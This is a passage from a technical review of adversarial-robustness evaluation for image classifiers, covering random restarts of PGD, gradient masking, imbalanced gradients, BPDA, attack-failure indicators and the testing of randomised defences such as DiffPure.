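The comparison between 27.9% and 0.6% is less direct than it looks, because the 27.9% belongs to an Inception v3 network and Engstrom and colleagues attacked a residual network. Kannan and colleagues accepted the new result but privately told Engstrom's group that the figures in *Adversarial Logit Pairing* came from other, unreleased networks. Mosbach and colleagues also objected that the broken network had learned to classify from clean images alone, whereas Kannan and colleagues mainly recommended combining adversarial logit pairing with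 adversarial training.

Mosbach and colleagues therefore tested both versions, and the results depend on the dataset. On MNIST, adversarial logit pairing alone ended at 88.9%, against 88.0% for full adversarial training and 88.2% for training on half clean and half adversarial images. They report a gain of 1.7 points in the text, which does not match their table. With 1,000 test images, each figure has a standard error of about one point, so these networks are practically tied.

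On MNIST, full adversarial training combined with adversarial logit pairing scored 1.4 points higher than adversarial training alone under the default attack, and 1.1 points higher after the attack was tuned. After 10,000 restarts, it scored 2.3 points lower. Part of its apparent advantage came from images on which the attack rarely succeeded.

On CIFAR-10, adversarial logit pairing alone still had higher robust accuracy than half-and-half adversarial training after 100 restarts, at 10.7% against 7.3%. The 3.4-point gap is more than twice its standard error, though each figure comes from a single trained network. On Tiny ImageNet, adversarial logit pairing raised the robust accuracy of half-and-half training from 9.4% to 13.5%. When all the training images were adversarial, it raised robust accuracy by only 0.2 points and lowered accuracy on unmodified images by 4.2 points.

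The Tiny ImageNet networks above were trained on targeted adversarial examples, as Kannan and colleagues had recommended. Engstrom and colleagues had objected that adversarial training should use examples that raise the loss for the correct label, and that targeting one particular wrong label makes the training weaker. Mosbach and colleagues found some support for this. With half-and-half training, untargeted examples raised accuracy under attack from 9.4% to 17.9%, and adding adversarial logit pairing raised it further to 20.1%. But the pairing also cut accuracy on unmodified images from 54.7% to 37.4%. Training only on untargeted examples gave just 19.6% accuracy on unmodified images and 12.5% under attack.

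Mosbach and colleagues concluded that adversarial logit pairing may add some robustness, but much less than its inventors claimed. They could not tell whether this gain was real, because a penalty that makes the loss harder to climb would also raise the measured robust accuracy. Their MNIST plots showed a local maximum at the original image for the network trained with adversarial logit pairing alone, yet that network withstood their strongest attack about as well as the adversarially trained ones. More restarts of the same attack could lower the measured accuracy, but if they did not, it would still be unclear whether the gain was real.

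### A hundred thousand restarts and the first-order conjecture

Kannan and colleagues had a reason to trust a single run of PGD. They cited Mądry and colleagues' argument that PGD is a "universal" first-order adversary. First-order attacks use only the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no first-order attack would find much better local maxima than PGD does, so a network that withstands PGD should withstand all first-order attacks.

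The main evidence came from an experiment with 100,000 restarts per image. The end points were about as far apart as random points in the box of allowed perturbations, yet their losses were nearly the same, which suggested that other gradient-based attacks would not find a much higher loss.

However, the published histograms cover only five examples from the MNIST and CIFAR-10 test sets. Five images can show what is typical but are likely to miss anything that affects only a few per cent of the data.

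The paper's own attack results suggest that such images exist. On the adversarially trained MNIST network, 20 restarts had the following effect:

| Steps per run | Robust accuracy, one restart | Robust accuracy, 20 restarts |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 93.2% | 90.4% |
| 100 | 91.8% | 89.3% |

With 40 steps, the extra restarts broke another 2.8% of the test images. If the five examples were a random sample, the chance that none of them came from this group would be 0.972⁵, or about 87%, so the histograms and the table are compatible.

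There is no matching comparison for CIFAR-10, because Mądry and colleagues give no robust accuracies for repeated starts there.

The logit pairing results limit the conjecture without refuting it. PGD is itself a first-order attack, and it broke clean pairing and squeezing after Mosbach and colleagues tuned it and repeated it thousands of times. The results contradict the assumption that one run with standard settings is as good as PGD can do. Mądry and colleagues had found that the final losses barely vary in networks trained ordinarily or adversarially on PGD examples, but this did not carry over to a network trained with a different penalty.

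### A moderate fall in a sound defence

If restarts lower the robust accuracy of nearly every network, a fall by itself is poor evidence of gradient masking. The CIFAR-10 network in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* is a useful benchmark for the size of fall to expect. It was trained adversarially on ImageNet images shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels, then adapted to CIFAR-10 with five more passes of adversarial training. Its robust accuracy fell from 57.4% under a 20-step attack to 52.9% under Mosbach's test with 1,000 restarts. Longer runs account for only 0.2 points of the fall. The other 4.3 points have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 7.5, if the smaller set of images in Mosbach's test was a random sample.

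The network still looked more robust than its predecessor, but its lead shrank from 11.6 points to 7.1. The earlier adversarially trained network had scored 45.8% under a weaker attack. This comparison puts the newer network at a disadvantage, because nobody tested the older one with 1,000 restarts, which would probably have lowered its score too.

Accuracy under attack falls by similar amounts in other adversarially trained networks. In the study by Mosbach and colleagues, restarts lowered it by 4.7 points on MNIST, 0.9 on CIFAR-10 and 3.2 on Tiny ImageNet. On the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, they lowered it by between 2.5 and 2.8 points. A fall of up to about five points is therefore not unusual for an adversarially trained network, though it would be alarming in a network that started at 7%.

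### One restart against several in recent studies

Three papers from 2025 and 2026 used restarts to check comparisons between models. In each, the restarts could have changed the measured robustness, the ranking of the models, or neither.

*Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* compares standard vision transformers with a variant that subtracts one attention map from another to suppress irrelevant parts of the image. The networks had no special defence, and small perturbations generally fooled the variant more easily. Using three random starts per image instead of averaging over runs raised the attack's success rates across CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, but the variant remained more vulnerable than the standard transformers.

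The path-finding agents in *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* gave a similar result on weaker evidence. The paper compares an undefended policy with two trained to resist attack. Going from one random start to five lowered the share of agents that reached their goals by 3 to 8 points, and the order of the three policies stayed the same:

| Policy | Success at budget 0.20 | Success at budget 0.30 |
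|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 72.5% | 42.5% |
| Adversarial training | 79.2% | 68.3% |
| Adversarial training with an added smoothness term | 82.5% | 75.8% |

Each figure comes from 30 episodes with four agents, or 120 agents in all. At the smaller budget, the two defended policies differ by four agents, which is too few to establish a ranking. The larger gaps at the higher budget are more convincing.

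There is also a reason to doubt the attack. According to the paper's introduction, a single gradient step with a budget of 0.20 cuts the undefended policy's success rate to 2.5%, but ten-step PGD with five restarts and the same budget left it at 72.5%. A many-step attack should not do so much worse than a one-step attack, so either the two figures describe different conditions or PGD was searching badly. One possible cause is that the attack is designed to change each agent's usual action, which does not always stop the agent from reaching its goal. More restarts would not fix this, because each one would use the same objective.

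*Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* is the most informative of the three because it also varied the number of steps. It attacked 42 image encoders, networks that turn images into features for other systems to use, with five restarts for each of two step sizes. ViT-B/16 kept 60.1% of its originally correct classifications with ten steps, but 8.4% with 200. DINO ViT-S/16 lost only 2.0 points from the same change. Of the 42 encoders, 17 lost at least 20 points, and scores under the ten-step attack gave practically no indication of which ones would (a rank correlation of −0.006).

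A quantity that the paper calls drift did predict the losses. For each image, drift measures how much more a ten-step attack reduces the correct label's lead over the highest-scoring wrong label than a one-step attack does, relative to the reduction that the gradient at the original image predicts. On an encoder with high drift, extra steps keep strengthening the attack. The rank correlation between drift and the later loss was 0.81 with five restarts and 0.72 with one, so the extra restarts improved the prediction somewhat, but a single restart already gave most of the information.

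For these encoders, then, more steps could overturn the ranking from five restarts of a ten-step attack. The longer attack took 41 GPU-hours, against about 2 for the short one. Four encoders trained for robustness did no worse when the steps increased from 10 to 200, although the paper's perturbation budget was small enough to leave these networks a large margin.

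## Weak defences that survive random restarts

Restarts exposed the weakness of logit pairing, but a model's gradients can be misleading even when restarts barely lower its robust accuracy. A restart changes only the starting point. Every run uses the same loss function and the same gradients, so a fault that extends across the whole box makes every run fail. Stable accuracy shows only that *p* is very small for the unbroken images, which may still be vulnerable. The check against gradient masking in *MemLoss* nevertheless infers from stable accuracy that the gradients are sound.

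### Imbalanced gradients

Many attacks replace cross-entropy with the margin loss, $z_{\max} - z_y$, where $z_y$ is the score of the correct label and $z_{\max}$ is the highest score among the wrong ones. The model is wrong when the margin is positive. An attack can increase the margin by raising $z_{\max}$ or lowering $z_y$, and the margin's gradient is the sum of the gradients of $z_{\max}$ and $-z_y$. If these two gradients have opposite signs at a pixel, the larger one determines which way the attack changes it. *Imbalanced Gradients* uses that term for cases where one gradient dominates and misdirects the attack.

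The paper illustrates the problem with a graph for an input that consists of one number, $x$. The input starts at 0 and may move anywhere between −2 and 2. The following scores have the same features, with label 1 as the correct one:

$$z_1(x) = \begin{cases} 4.8 & \text{if } x < -1.8 \\ 3 - x & \text{if } x \ge -1.8 \end{cases} \qquad z_2(x) = \begin{cases} 0.9 + 25(-1.8 - x) & \text{if } x < -1.8 \\ -0.5x & \text{if } x \ge -1.8 \end{cases}$$

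At $x = 0$ the scores are 3 and 0. Moving right lowers $z_1$ twice as fast as it lowers $z_2$, so the margin rises and the attack goes right. It ends at $x = 2$ with scores of 1 and −1, so the model is still correct. The attack ends at the same point from every start above −1.8. A start below −1.8 has probability 0.05 and leads to $x = -2$, where the scores are 4.8 and 5.9 and the attack succeeds.

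An attack that ignores $z_1$ and raises $z_2$ moves left from every starting point, so it always succeeds on the first run. Twenty restarts with the margin loss succeed with probability 0.64. Cross-entropy is no better here, because with two labels it rises and falls with the margin. In an image with thousands of pixel values, the share of good starting points can be far below 0.05.

*Imbalanced Gradients* found signs of the problem in four published CIFAR-10 defences. On all four, PGD broke more images by raising $z_{\max}$ alone than by raising the full margin, even though raising $z_{\max}$ alone ignores the correct label's score. On a network with standard adversarial training, raising the full margin broke more images, as expected.

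The paper's margin decomposition attack exploits this. Each run starts at a random point and takes 100 steps. For the first 20 steps, the attack uses only one term of the margin, alternating between the two terms from one restart to the next. It uses the full margin for the other 80. The table shows robust accuracy, in per cent, under this attack and under PGD.

| Defence | PGD, 40 steps | PGD, 100 restarts of 400 steps | Margin decomposition |
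|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial interpolation | 72.5 | 70.7 | 45.1 |
| Feature scattering | 68.6 | 64.1 | 42.2 |
| Sensible adversarial training | 59.9 | 56.0 | 39.9 |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 61.0 | 64.1 | 39.4 |

The restarted attack took 40,000 gradient steps per image but left robust accuracy 16 to 26 points higher than margin decomposition did. It ran on only 1,000 random test images, which probably explains the apparent rise for bilateral adversarial training. That network comes from Wang and Zhang, who had reported that a random start makes very little difference to a long PGD attack. Even if they were correct, their observation is weak evidence of how robust the network was.

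Margin decomposition also uses a much larger initial step size than the restarted PGD attack, so the table does not isolate the effect of the loss. A comparison using SPSA, the gradient-free attack described earlier, does isolate it. With the same number of steps and samples, switching SPSA to the decomposed loss raised its success rate from 24.8% to 40.3% on adversarial interpolation, from 28.2% to 45.6% on feature scattering and from 37.9% to 48.8% on sensible adversarial training.

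A stronger version of margin decomposition, which targets each wrong label in turn, reduced the accuracy of all four defences to between 34.9% and 37.5%. Targeting was less reliable without margin decomposition. A targeted attack using the ordinary margin loss lowered feature scattering to 43.4% but left adversarial interpolation at 66.3%.

*Imbalanced Gradients* suggests that a common cause is label smoothing, a training technique that gives part of each training label's probability to the wrong classes. This encourages the network to score those classes equally, so their scores respond weakly to the pixels and the correct label's score dominates the gradient. Adding label smoothing to ordinary training raised accuracy under PGD from 0% to 10.9%, but margin decomposition still made the network misclassify every image. With adversarial training, smoothing raised accuracy under PGD from 45.3%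 to 51.2% but left accuracy under margin decomposition almost unchanged, at 44.5% compared with 44.7%.

A tester can measure the imbalance without running an attack. Among the pixel values where the two terms disagree, let $r_1$ be the total size of the margin's gradient where $z_{\max}$ wins, and $r_2$ the total where $-z_y$ wins. The gradient imbalance ratio is

$$\text{GIR} = \max\left(\frac{r_1}{r_2},\; \frac{r_2}{r_1}\right)$$

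A ratio near 1 means that the terms are balanced. A high ratio is a reason to try another loss, but it does not predict how far PGD has overestimated robustness. The MART defence has a higher ratio than sensible adversarial training, yet it kept 51.5% accuracy under margin decomposition, while sensible adversarial training kept 39.9%.

### A front end that hides the gradient

Changing the loss may not help if the gradients of every score are misleading. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, describe an extreme example. They placed a small image-denoising network in front of an ordinary classifier, froze the classifier, and trained the denoiser on adversarial examples. They trained for at most one pass through the data, with a learning rate of around one millionth.

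The front end should not block the gradient, because it is convolutional and differentiable throughout and has a skip connection, a shortcut that usually helps gradients pass through a network. Even so, PGD with 50 steps and five restarts hardly lowered accuracy. The table gives accuracy in per cent for three models with the front end.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | ImageNet, ResNet-18 | ImageNet, vision transformer |
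|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 70 | 82 |
| PGD, 50 steps with 5 restarts | 88 | 68 | 79 |
| Gradient attacks from AutoAttack, a standard suite | 75 | 28 | 48 |
| Square, a gradient-free attack | 1 | 2 | 21 |
| PGD with gradients estimated from outputs | 5 | 23 | 62 |
| PGD that bypasses the front end | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The front end barely changes the image, so the attack in the last row computes the gradient of the classifier alone and checks the resulting image on the complete model. This gradient was useful enough to break every image in the sample with five restarts of ten steps each, or 50 steps per image. The PGD attack in the second row also used five restarts, but it followed the complete model's own gradient and broke almost none of the images with 250 steps per image.

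The gradient-free attacks exposed the problem clearly on CIFAR-10 but not on the ImageNet transformer, where they left accuracies of 21% and 62%. The same attacks left 18% and 60% on the transformer without the front end, so the defence had added practically nothing. A gradient-free attack is more informative if the tester also runs it on the undefended model, because the defended model's accuracy alone could make the defence seem useful.

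The masking was even stronger when Boytsov and colleagues used a classifier that had been adversarially trained with a small budget of 2/255. On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack's gradient attacks reduced accuracy only from 95.2% to 92.4%, and adding Square lowered it to 41.0%. Adversarial examples made for the classifier without its front end reduced the complete model's accuracy to 15.2%.

Raising the perturbation budget also showed that the defence was weak. The accuracy of ordinary adversarially trained networks fell quickly as the budget grew. With the front end, accuracy fell much more slowly and was still above zero at a budget of 1, where the attacker can replace the image with any other.

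### Missing and saturated gradients

Some defences have no usable gradient anywhere. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, so that on ten levels a value of 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. A tiny change in the value usually leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero. At the boundary between two levels, the row changes abruptly and has no gradient. Since the attack has no gradient to follow from any starting point, each restart is only a random guess.

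*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* introduced a remedy called Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attack runs the model as usual to find its output, but replaces the troublesome component with a smooth approximation when it computes the gradient. If a component $g$ leaves the image roughly unchanged, the simplest approximation is to treat its derivative as that of a function that returns its input:

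$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\Big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_z f(z)\Big|_{z=g(\hat{x})}$$

Here $f$ is the rest of the network and $\hat{x}$ is the attack's current point. Each gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack may need more steps, but it has a direction to follow. The paper used BPDA and found that thermometer encoding alone gave no measurable improvement over an undefended network. Boytsov and colleagues' bypass is a variant of BPDA.

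Other defences run an optimisation loop on the image before classifying it. In principle the attacker can compute a gradient through the loop, but that gradient may shrink towards zero or grow out of control. The paper solves this by writing the image as $x = h(z)$, where $h$ is differentiable and produces only images that the loop leaves unchanged. The attacker can then search over $z$ without needing a gradient through the loop.

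In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues corrected the evaluations of several published defences, using 100 test images for each. Defensive distillation kept 95% accuracy under PGD because its output probabilities were saturated. When they computed the loss from the scores instead, accuracy fell to 1%.

They also tested a model that compresses each image as a JPEG before classifying it and distorts its output probabilities with an extra layer. Examples made for the undefended network left its accuracy at 74%. PGD with BPDA through both components reduced it to 1%. (The text says 0.01%, but the table gives 0.01 as a fraction, and a single image out of 100 is already 1%.)

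The k-winners-take-all defence also has a gradient everywhere, but that gradient is almost useless. The defence keeps only the largest activations in each layer, so the loss jumps between neighbouring points. Pintor and colleagues averaged the gradient over 2,000 noisy copies of the image, took more steps and kept the best point of each run. Together, these changes lowered accuracy from 67% to 9%.

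### Training on the test itself

A random start is least informative when the developer has trained the model against an attack that uses one. Tramèr and colleagues trained an MNIST network on examples from R+FGSM, their attack that takes a random step and then one gradient step. The network classified more than 90% of new R+FGSM examples correctly, but only 18.0% of those from 20-step PGD.

Both attacks start at a random point, so the number of gradient steps is the more important difference. Tramèr and colleagues do not report a result for repeated R+FGSM runs, and many restarts might have revealed part of the weakness. But relying on restarts would be unwise, because the network was trained to withstand this attack from random points.

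Training on one-step examples can also go well for a while and then fail abruptly, which researchers call catastrophic overfitting. The network's accuracy against the one-step training attack stays high or even rises, while its accuracy under PGD collapses. The cause is probably the misleading curvature near the images, which Tramèr and colleagues described. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* reports results for several networks trained on CIFAR-10, including one that collapsed in this way. The table shows accuracy in per cent at a test budget of 8/255.

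| Training attack | Unmodified images | FGSM | PGD, 25 steps | SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM at 8/255, no collapse | 67.0 | 33.5 | 27.5 | 40.0 |
| FGSM at 8/255, collapsed | 78.0 | 73.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| FGSM at 16/255 | 71.0 | 77.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

A tester who used only FGSM would rate the collapsed network almost 40 points higher. The network in the last row even classified FGSM examples more accurately than unmodified images. One possible reason is that the network learned to read the correct label from the perturbation, which FGSM computes using that label.

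Drawing the training attack's starting point from the whole box helps but does not always prevent a collapse. Schwinn, Raab and Eskofier (2020), in *Towards Rapid and Robust Adversarial Training with One-Step Attacks*, note that this method works only with certain step sizes and that training must be stopped when accuracy under PGD drops. Addepalli, Jain and Babu (2022), in *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training*, train with a two-step attack instead. To prevent gradient masking, they raise the budget gradually and average the network's weights over training.

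Monitoring accuracy under PGD during training may not be enough to catch a weak defence. Schwinn and colleagues found that networks trained with random-start FGSM often resisted gradient-based attacks but had no robustness against SPSA. Their PGD attack took 50 steps of 2ε/50, just enough to cross the box in a straight line, so a longer attack might have found some of the adversarial examples that SPSA found. Still, a developer who used that PGD attack to decide when to stop training would have missed the weakness.

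### The five signs of obfuscated gradients

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examined nine defences from ICLR 2018 and concluded that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Its new attacks defeated six of those completely and one partially. The paper also gives five signs that a defence may be blocking the attack's search. The table lists them and how random restarts affect each.

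| Sign | Effect of random restarts |
|---|---|
| A one-step attack succeeds more often than a many-step attack | Cannot trigger the sign, and may hide it by strengthening the many-step attack |
| A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box attack | Cannot trigger the sign, and may hide it by strengthening the white-box attack |
| An attack with an unlimited budget fails on some images | Cannot trigger the sign, and may hide it because a very distant start can fool the model by itself |
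| Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss | Can trigger the sign if a starting point fools the model before any gradient step |
| A larger budget does not raise the success rate | Cannot trigger the sign, which requires runs at two or more budgets |

Restarts can therefore reveal only the sign that involves random sampling, and they do so inefficiently, because 20 restarts include only 20 random samples and the paper suggests 100,000 or more. For the other signs, it is better to compare single runs first and add restarts afterwards. In particular, an attack with an unlimited budget should start at the original image, so that any success comes from the gradient.

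*Imbalanced Gradients* checked its four defences for these signs and found none. PGD succeeded more often than FGSM on every defence, SPSA did slightly worse than PGD, and adversarial examples transferred from undefended networks succeeded only about 10% of the time. An attack with a perturbation budget of 255/255 succeeded on every image, and 100,000 random samples around each of 1,000 images that had withstood attack included no adversarial examples. The paper concludes that checking for these signs cannot detect imbalanced gradients.

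That conclusion seems too strong, because a budget of 255/255 is a poor test of how accuracy changes as the budget grows. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* ran PGD at both 8/255 and 16/255. Doubling the budget lowered accuracy by only 3.5 points for adversarial interpolation and 6.0 for feature scattering, compared with 26 to 34 points for the other nine published defences in the paper's comparison. A tester who doubled the budget would have had good reason to suspect both defences. The two papers also report different results for adversarial interpolation under an unlimited budget. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* still found 4.0% accuracy, though the attacks had different settings.

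### The six indicators of attack failure

The five signs come from comparing attacks. Pintor and colleagues look mostly within a single attack for evidence that it has gone wrong, using six indicators that are each either on or off for a given image.

| Indicator | When it is on | Effect of random restarts |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient at the image is zero, or computing it produces an error | Cannot trigger it, but gradients at the random starts show whether the problem extends beyond the image |
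| Unstable predictions | The loss differs by at least 10% on average between the image and 100 points very close to it | Cannot trigger it, because the starts are too far away |
| Silent success | A run passes through an adversarial example but ends at a point that does not fool the model | Can trigger it, since every run is another opportunity |
| Incomplete optimisation | The last ten steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | Can trigger it, especially if short runs start far from where they need to go |
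| Transfer failure | The attack fools a substitute model but not the real one | Can trigger it, but more restarts on a poor substitute may not solve the problem |
| Unconstrained attack failure | An attack with an unlimited budget fails | Cannot trigger it, and may hide it |

Random restarts can't show whether predictions are unstable, because they sample points too far from the original image. Pintor and colleagues sample within a Euclidean distance of 0.001, while a uniform start on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 is about 1.0 from the image. The loss at two such starts can differ because the model responds to large changes, even if it is perfectly smooth at the smaller scale.

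Silent success is a fault in an attack's code that makes it return the last point of a run even if an earlier one fooled the model. Pintor and colleagues found it in the PGD implementations of four popular libraries: Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks.

An attack whose optimisation is incomplete needs more steps. One defence combined several networks and trained them to differ. It kept 48% accuracy under ten-step PGD, and the indicator was on for every image, but accuracy fell to zero with 100 steps.

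Unconstrained attack failure is harder to interpret. Pintor and colleagues check for it on ten images and flag the evaluation if the attack fails on even one. They flagged the evaluations of all six recent robust models they tested and called them unreliable. For the network from *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, the attack failed on three or four of the ten images, depending on the loss. Yet *Measuring the False Sense of Security* reports zero accuracy for that defence under an unlimited budget. A failure on a few images may therefore come from the settings of the unlimited attack and does not imply that the robust accuracy reported at the normal budget is far too high.

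Pintor and colleagues warn that a model can still be vulnerable to a stronger attack even when none of their indicators is triggered. Imbalanced gradients are a likely example, since the gradient is available and an unlimited attack can succeed.

### Choosing further checks

Once restarts stop helping, the easiest next step is usually to double the perturbation budget and repeat the attack. This needs no new code, and it would have raised suspicion about both the convolutional front end and adversarial interpolation. However, it cannot measure robust accuracy at the original budget, because any new adversarial examples may exceed that budget.

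Switching to another loss can change the direction of every step, which a restart cannot do. The tester should choose a loss that differs substantially from the first. Cross-entropy and the margin loss both contain the correct label's score, and on the four defences with imbalanced gradients, attacking cross-entropy gave almost the same results as lowering that score alone. Computing the loss from scores instead of probabilities helps when the probabilities are saturated, and raising a wrong label's score helps when the correct label's score dominates.

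Targeted attacks try each wrong label separately, so they can find adversarial examples for labels that the untargeted attack never approached. On CIFAR-10 this means nine attacks per image. Targeted attacks still need a suitable loss, as the 66.3% for adversarial interpolation shows.

Transferred examples are made with a different model's gradients, which the defence cannot mask. Examples from ordinary undefended networks rarely fool an adversarially trained one, so their failure in *Imbalanced Gradients* is weak evidence. The best source model is often the defended model without its suspicious component, as in the front-end experiment. Tramèr and colleagues found that adding a random step made one-step examples transfer less well, so it is worth generating some starting from the original image.

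Gradient-free attacks don't use the model's gradients, but they estimate a direction from many outputs and can be misled by the same loss. On a sound model, they normally do worse than PGD. Boytsov and colleagues found that an adversarially trained ResNet-18 kept 53% accuracy under PGD with estimated gradients and 42% under standard PGD. In *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, SPSA left 2.5 to 12.5 points more accuracy than PGD on the nine published defences without signs of masking, but half a point less on adversarial interpolation and feature scattering. A gradient-free attack that only matches PGD may therefore be a weak warning of masking.

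An attack adapted to the defence requires the most work. The tester has to find which component disrupts the search and then replace its gradient, change the loss or search over different variables. Pintor and colleagues consider this difficult to automate. But adapting the attack reduced the accuracy of the JPEG model to 1% and that of every front-end model in the table above to zero.

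## Randomised defences and success by repetition

Restarts can also make a randomised defence look weaker than it is. The output of such a defence varies from call to call, even for the same input. Some add noise to the image, some hide random pixels, and others draw random numbers inside the network. Each restart gives the attack a new starting point and the defence new random draws, and either change can turn a failure into a success.

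### How repetition breaks an unmodified image

Suppose a defence misclassifies an unmodified image on 1% of calls, independently each time. The chance of at least one error in 100 calls is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63.4\%$$

although nobody has changed a pixel. A tester who counts any single error as a break is measuring repetition, not the effect of the starting point.

An attack calls the classifier many more times than it restarts. The pseudocode given earlier checks the label at the start of each run and after every step, so ten restarts of 100 steps make 1,010 checks. If the classifier mislabels an image 1% of the time, at least one check returns a wrong label with probability 99.996%. The attack would "break" almost every such image even if its gradients were useless.

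Repeated calls help an attacker only if the defence's errors vary from call to call. A defence that always misclassifies the same 1% of images and never errs on the rest has an average error rate of 1%, but calling it again on the same image never changes the result. The tester therefore needs an error rate for each image.

In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023), Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues measured how repeated attempts affect randomised smoothing, a defence that classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote. They classified 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image and grouped the results into separate votes. The simulated attacker resubmitted the same image without optimising a perturbation. Even with 100 copies per vote, as in the original defence, accuracy over repeated attempts fell below that of a version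 that reused the same noise every time.

They conclude that a randomised classifier is always more vulnerable to a persistent attacker than its deterministic counterpart. This is true on average over the choice of noise, but not for every image. A classifier with a fixed noise pattern can misclassify an image that it would get right with most other patterns, and it will then do so on every call.

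### Repeating the calls without the attack

The simplest control is to run the defence on the unmodified image as many times as the attack checked the label, and to score the results by the same rule. If the attack breaks 640 of 1,000 images and the control breaks 630, the attack has done little better than repetition alone.

This control becomes less informative as the number of calls grows. Suppose a perturbation raises an image's error rate from 1% to 5%. The table shows the chance of at least one error.

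| Calls | Unmodified image, 1% error rate | Perturbed image, 5% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 40.1% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 99.4% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | almost 100% |

After 1,000 calls, the perturbation's effect is invisible.

It also helps to repeat the attack from the original image as many times as from random points, with new noise in each run. If these runs break about as many images as the random starts do, the gain comes from the new noise rather than the starting points.

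### Fixing the random draws during the search

A tester can remove the problem by making the defence use the same random draws on every call. The output then depends only on the input, so restarts again test the effect of the starting point.

*Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* did this for its restart tests. Its classifier adds noise to an internal layer, makes 100 predictions and takes a majority vote. It can also reject an image if too few predictions agree. The paper estimates a 0.45% chance that the classifier gives the wrong class for an image the paper counts as correct. At that rate, repeating the vote 100 times would produce at least one error 36% of the time.

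With the noise vectors fixed and no rejection, going from one restart to ten lowered robust accuracy from 54.61% to 54.57% on CIFAR-10, and from 29.16% to 29.01% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 categories. For a deterministic, adversarially trained network, robust accuracy did not change on CIFAR-10 and fell by 0.17 points on CIFAR-100. The starting point therefore mattered very little for either network, at least within ten restarts. The paper does not report the same test with fresh noise, so it is unknown how large an error the fixed noise avoided.

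Fixing the draws also helps the tester check the attack. Carlini and colleagues advise that an attack that fails with the randomness fixed is probably not working correctly. Once it succeeds, the tester can gradually restore the randomness and see whether the success rate falls. They also warn that gradient-free attacks do badly against randomised models, so a failed gradient-free attack is weak evidence of robustness unless the tester has fixed the draws.

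A deterministic model also allows a brute-force check. Lucas and colleagues searched slices of one to six dimensions around each image, using a grid, random points and PGD, and pooled the vulnerable images that any method found. On an undefended network, ten PGD restarts found practically all of them. On a network with the k-winners-take-all defence, restarts helped considerably but still missed some vulnerable images. One run found 63% of the pool, ten found 86% and twenty found 91%, while the grid found 95%.

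### What a fixed draw leaves out

The version with fixed noise is a different model, and its robust accuracy may differ greatly from the original's. For example, the defence DiffPure adds noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model (a type of image generator). Lucas and colleagues measured 88% robust accuracy for the randomised version, 67% for a version with one fixed noise pattern, and 83% for a version that alternated between two patterns.

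They infer that most of DiffPure's robustness comes from removing noise rather than from randomness. But an attacker can easily look for a perturbation that works under two known patterns, so a rise of 16 points suggests that the attack worked poorly under even slight variation. Other evaluations support this. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Yuezhang and Wei, 2025) cites estimates for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 of 70.64% in the original paper, 46.84% with gradients averaged over draws, and 16.8% with the randomness controlled. Both the 67% and the 16.8% are for a deterministic version, so the attack behind the 67% probably missed many adversarial examples, although the settings may differ.

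*ADBM* (2024) reports 45.83% accuracy under attack for DiffPure, close to the estimate with averaged gradients. Switching to a sampler that removes noise deterministically lowered this to 41.21%, even though accuracy on unmodified images rose from 90.49% to 93.50%. The switch removed only part of the randomness, because the defence still added random noise at the start.

Yuezhang and Wei explain why a perturbation that works under one random draw may fail under another. In their measurements, DiffPure's internal noise affected the cleaned image about 170 times as much as small changes to the input did. They divide measured robustness into a genuine part, which remains when the noise is fixed, and a residual, which exists because random noise makes good attacks harder to find.

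Whether the residual should count depends on what the attacker knows. To attack a fixed draw, the attacker must know the noise in advance. Carlini and colleagues allow a defence to keep its noise secret if it draws new noise for each prediction and the attacker knows the distribution. They would not allow it to keep secret a single random vector that it adds to every output, because an attacker could work out the vector from the outputs. The 16.8% therefore applies to an attacker who knows more than a defence with fresh noise has to allow for.

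### Averaging gradients over draws

To attack a defence with unknown noise, the tester needs a perturbation that works under many draws. Expectation over transformation (EOT) looks for one that raises the average loss over the defence's random draws. At each step, the attack computes the gradient under several draws and follows their average:

$$g = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \nabla_x L(\theta, x, y;\, r_k)$$

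Here $r_k$ is one random draw and $K$ is the number of draws. If the tester reuses the same $K$ draws at every step and in every restart, the search stays deterministic and runs differ only in their starting point. But with too few draws, the attack may find a perturbation that works only for those draws.

The number of draws, $K$, varies between papers. *Random Sampling for Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification* (2024) uses 5, and *TARO* (2026) uses 20 in one of its tests. Each draw needs its own gradient, so ten restarts of 100 steps with 20 draws per step require 20,000 gradients per image. The tester should increase $K$ until robust accuracy stops falling, as with the number of steps.

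Averaging does not always strengthen the attack. In *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing*, ordinary PGD left 54.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while averaging over 10, 50 or 100 draws left between 54.4% and 54.6%. The paper reasonably takes this as a sign that its noise was not disrupting the gradients. Yuezhang and Wei, however, find that EOT cannot remove the masking caused by randomness in diffusion models. Robust accuracy may therefore still be too high after it stops falling as $K$ grows.

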